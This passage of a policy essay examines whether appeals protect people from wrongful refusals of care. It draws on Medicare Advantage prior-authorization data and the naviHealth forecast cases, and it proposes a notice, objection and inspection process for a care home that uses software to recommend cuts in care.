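Organisations often cite the right to appeal as a safeguard, and the best figures for testing this claim come from Medicare Advantage. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), plans refused 4.1 million requests for care in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the plans wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they appealed.

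As with the 2023 figures, this does not mean that about 80% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF also notes that some reversals may have happened because the first request lacked necessary documents. In those cases, both the refusal and the later approval could have been correct.

About 380,000 refusals were reversed, which is 9% of the total. Nobody reviewed the 3.6 million that patients did not appeal, so the published figures are compatible with almost any error rate.

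| Share of unappealed refusals that an appeal would have reversed | Total that should have been reversed | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 million | 9% |
| 20% | 1.1 million | 27% |
| 80.7%, as among the appealed refusals | 3.3 million | 81% |
| All | 4.0 million | 98% |

Comparing insurers does not settle the question either. Kaiser's patients appealed just 1.6% of refusals and won 51% of those appeals, both the lowest shares among the insurers compared. If people appealed only the most obvious mistakes, an insurer with so few appeals should lose an unusually high share of them. But Kaiser runs its own hospitals, so its refusals may be of a different kind. The plans did not have to report figures by type of service, so these data do not show how often they wrongly refused nursing-home care. Medicare is collecting more detailed figures in a pilot this year and expects to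 require them from all plans in 2027.

A random sample of refusals includes those that nobody appealed. For a 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the inspector general of the US health department had experts review a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules and that the plans should probably have approved them. Patients appealed 7.5% of refusals that year and won more than eight in ten appeals, so plans reversed roughly 6% of refusals. On these figures, appeals corrected at most about half of the mistakes, and probably fewer, because some of the reversed refusals would have been correct on the original documents. The sample was small and is now old, but it is better evidence about unappealed refusals than appeal records are.

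Even people with help may have to persist for months. KFF Health News reports the case of Ken Drost, an 87-year-old in Wisconsin who had a lawyer from an organisation that represents older people. He was recovering from hip surgery and needed help to get out of bed when his insurer wanted to stop paying for his nursing home after 16 days, exactly as long as naviHealth had predicted. He stayed another week, which cost $2,624, and lost two appeals. His insurer agreed to pay just before the hearing on his third appeal, so no judge ruled on the forecast and the next patient could not cite his case.

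Judith Sullivan's insurer stopped paying for her care before she could climb her front steps. She stayed in the care home another 18 days and received a bill for $10,406, which many people could not risk. Sullivan said another resident left when her plan stopped paying, fell two days later and went to hospital in an ambulance. A right to appeal gives little protection if the person must pay for her care, or go without it, until she wins. Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, gives better protection because a recipient who asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect generally keeps her services until the decision, although the state may try to recover the cost if she loses.

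The notices Drost and Sullivan received contained some identical sentences. Both said that a medical director had reviewed the case, but neither gave the director's name or specialty. Drost's notice, like Sullivan's, left out the conditions that made it hard for him to manage at home. People can't point out missing facts if they don't know which ones the reviewer considered.

### Who can help from outside

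A resident who wants to challenge a decision may meet several institutions with different powers.

| Institution | What it can do | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent advocate | Explain the decision, find out what the resident wants and speak for her | Change the result |
| Ombudsman | Investigate a complaint, recommend a remedy and look for others with the same problem | Force an organisation or government to comply |
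| Inspector | Visit, demand records and require a home to improve | Settle one resident's dispute |
| Court or tribunal | Order the organisation to act, within the limits the law sets | Find mistakes that nobody brings to it |

The role of an ombudsman varies between countries. In the United States, every state has a long-term care ombudsman whose staff and volunteers act more like advocates, visiting homes and taking up residents' complaints. In England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman investigates complaints about councils and care providers, normally after the organisation has had a chance to respond. The Care Quality Commission inspects homes but does not resolve individual complaints. English councils must arrange an advocate for anyone who would have substantial difficulty taking part in decisions about their care and has no suitable friend or relative to help.

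Any of these institutions can lack the power needed in a particular case. Australia's government only "noted" its Ombudsman's main recommendation on overrides, and the tribunal for disability funding may be able to order a new assessment but not restore the money. The Australian Human Rights Commission says that people must have enough information to understand a decision and "access meaningful review", but even an independent review isn't meaningful if the reviewer can't change the result.

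These institutions also depend on information from the home. An inspector who visits once a year will see a calm building and a complete set of approvals, but she will not learn how often the overseers catch the AI's errors unless the home reports it.

### An appeal route for the example home

The example home can't send a notice for each of its 200 daily recommendations. A carer who receives a fall alert has to act at once, and a night's staffing affects everyone on the floor. For alerts and staffing, the home can tell residents and families each month how often it accepted recommendations for fewer staff or checks, and what happened afterwards. It sends personal notices only for lasting cuts in one resident's care. If half of the two lasting changes a day reduce care, the home sends about 365 of these notices a year, or six per resident.

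A nurse hands over the notice and talks it through, because many residents can't read small print or will not remember a letter. It might read:

> From Monday 14 June we plan to check on you once a night instead of four times. Our software suggested this because you slept through on 19 of the last 21 nights. Nurse Amina Khan and the manager agreed. They looked at your skin on 10 June and found no redness. The software has no information about pain, worry or anything you have not told us. If you do not want this change, you can tell any member of staff, or ask your daughter or your advocate to tell us. You do not have to give a reason. If you object, someone from outside the home will decide within seven days, and we will keep checking four times a night until then. Objecting will not affect your care in any other way.

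The notice lists the facts the software and the staff used, so the resident can say that her heel has been sore since yesterday. It also names the people responsible. If the real reason for the cut is that the home is short of staff, the notice has to give that reason. Otherwise she will waste her objection on proving that she sleeps badly.

If the resident agrees, the change can start. If she doesn't answer, the home keeps her existing care for three days while a relative or advocate speaks to her, and does not treat her silence as consent. If she has dementia or no family nearby, the advocate gets a copy of the notice on the first day. The advocate should work for an organisation that the home can't dismiss, and should meet residents away from the staff who wash and feed them.

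A senior clinician from outside the home decides objections. She sees the resident, or asks someone independent to do so, and records her own view before she reads the software's recommendation. She must be able to restore the care herself. If she could only ask the manager to reconsider, the objection process would have the same weakness as a repeated disability assessment in Australia.

Two weeks after every cut that goes ahead, a carer who had no part in the decision visits the resident and checks whether she is worse. This catches some of the mistakes that nobody challenged.

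| Step | Assumption | Cost a year at £30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the notice | 365 notices, 10 minutes each | £1,800 |
| Existing care continues while someone checks on a resident who has not answered | A fifth of cases, 30 minutes of care a day for 3 days | £3,300 |
| Existing care continues during an objection | 12% of cases, 30 minutes of care a day for 7 days | £4,600 |
| Follow-up visit | One for each cut, 5 minutes each | £900 |
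| Total | | £10,600 |

The total leaves out the fees of the advocate and the outside clinician. At an error rate of 2%, about 7 of the 365 proposed cuts would be wrong each year. If the nurse and the manager catch 70% of them, about two remain for this route to find, so the home would spend at least £5,300 on each error. It may consider that reasonable for errors that could lead to a fall or a pressure injury. A home that can't afford it could stop using software to propose lasting cuts, which would remove most of the cost. The route also has value beyond catching errors, since a resident may have good reasons to refuse a clinically harmless change.

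Some residents will object just to keep their care for another week. The seven-day deadline limits how long this extra care lasts, and the outside clinician can refuse a second objection unless something has changed. The home should still record all objections, including those made in conversation. If a resident tells a carer "I don't want that" while getting dressed, the carer writes it down and starts the process for her.

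Every three months the home sends the inspector a short report. It gives the number of lasting cuts, objections and reversals, the time each objection took, and the results of the follow-up visits. It compares these figures for residents with dementia and those who speak little English with the figures for everyone else. It also gives the overseers' catch rate, the number of tests used to calculate it, and the false override rate. The home reports serious incidents to the inspector at once.

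When a quarter passes with no objections, the inspector should speak to some of the residents whose care was cut before treating this as good news. She could pick five of them herself, ask whether they remember the notice, and compare their present condition with the reasons given in it. If three of the five did not know anything had changed, the home has to contact everyone who received a notice that quarter and offer to restore their care while it explains the decision again.
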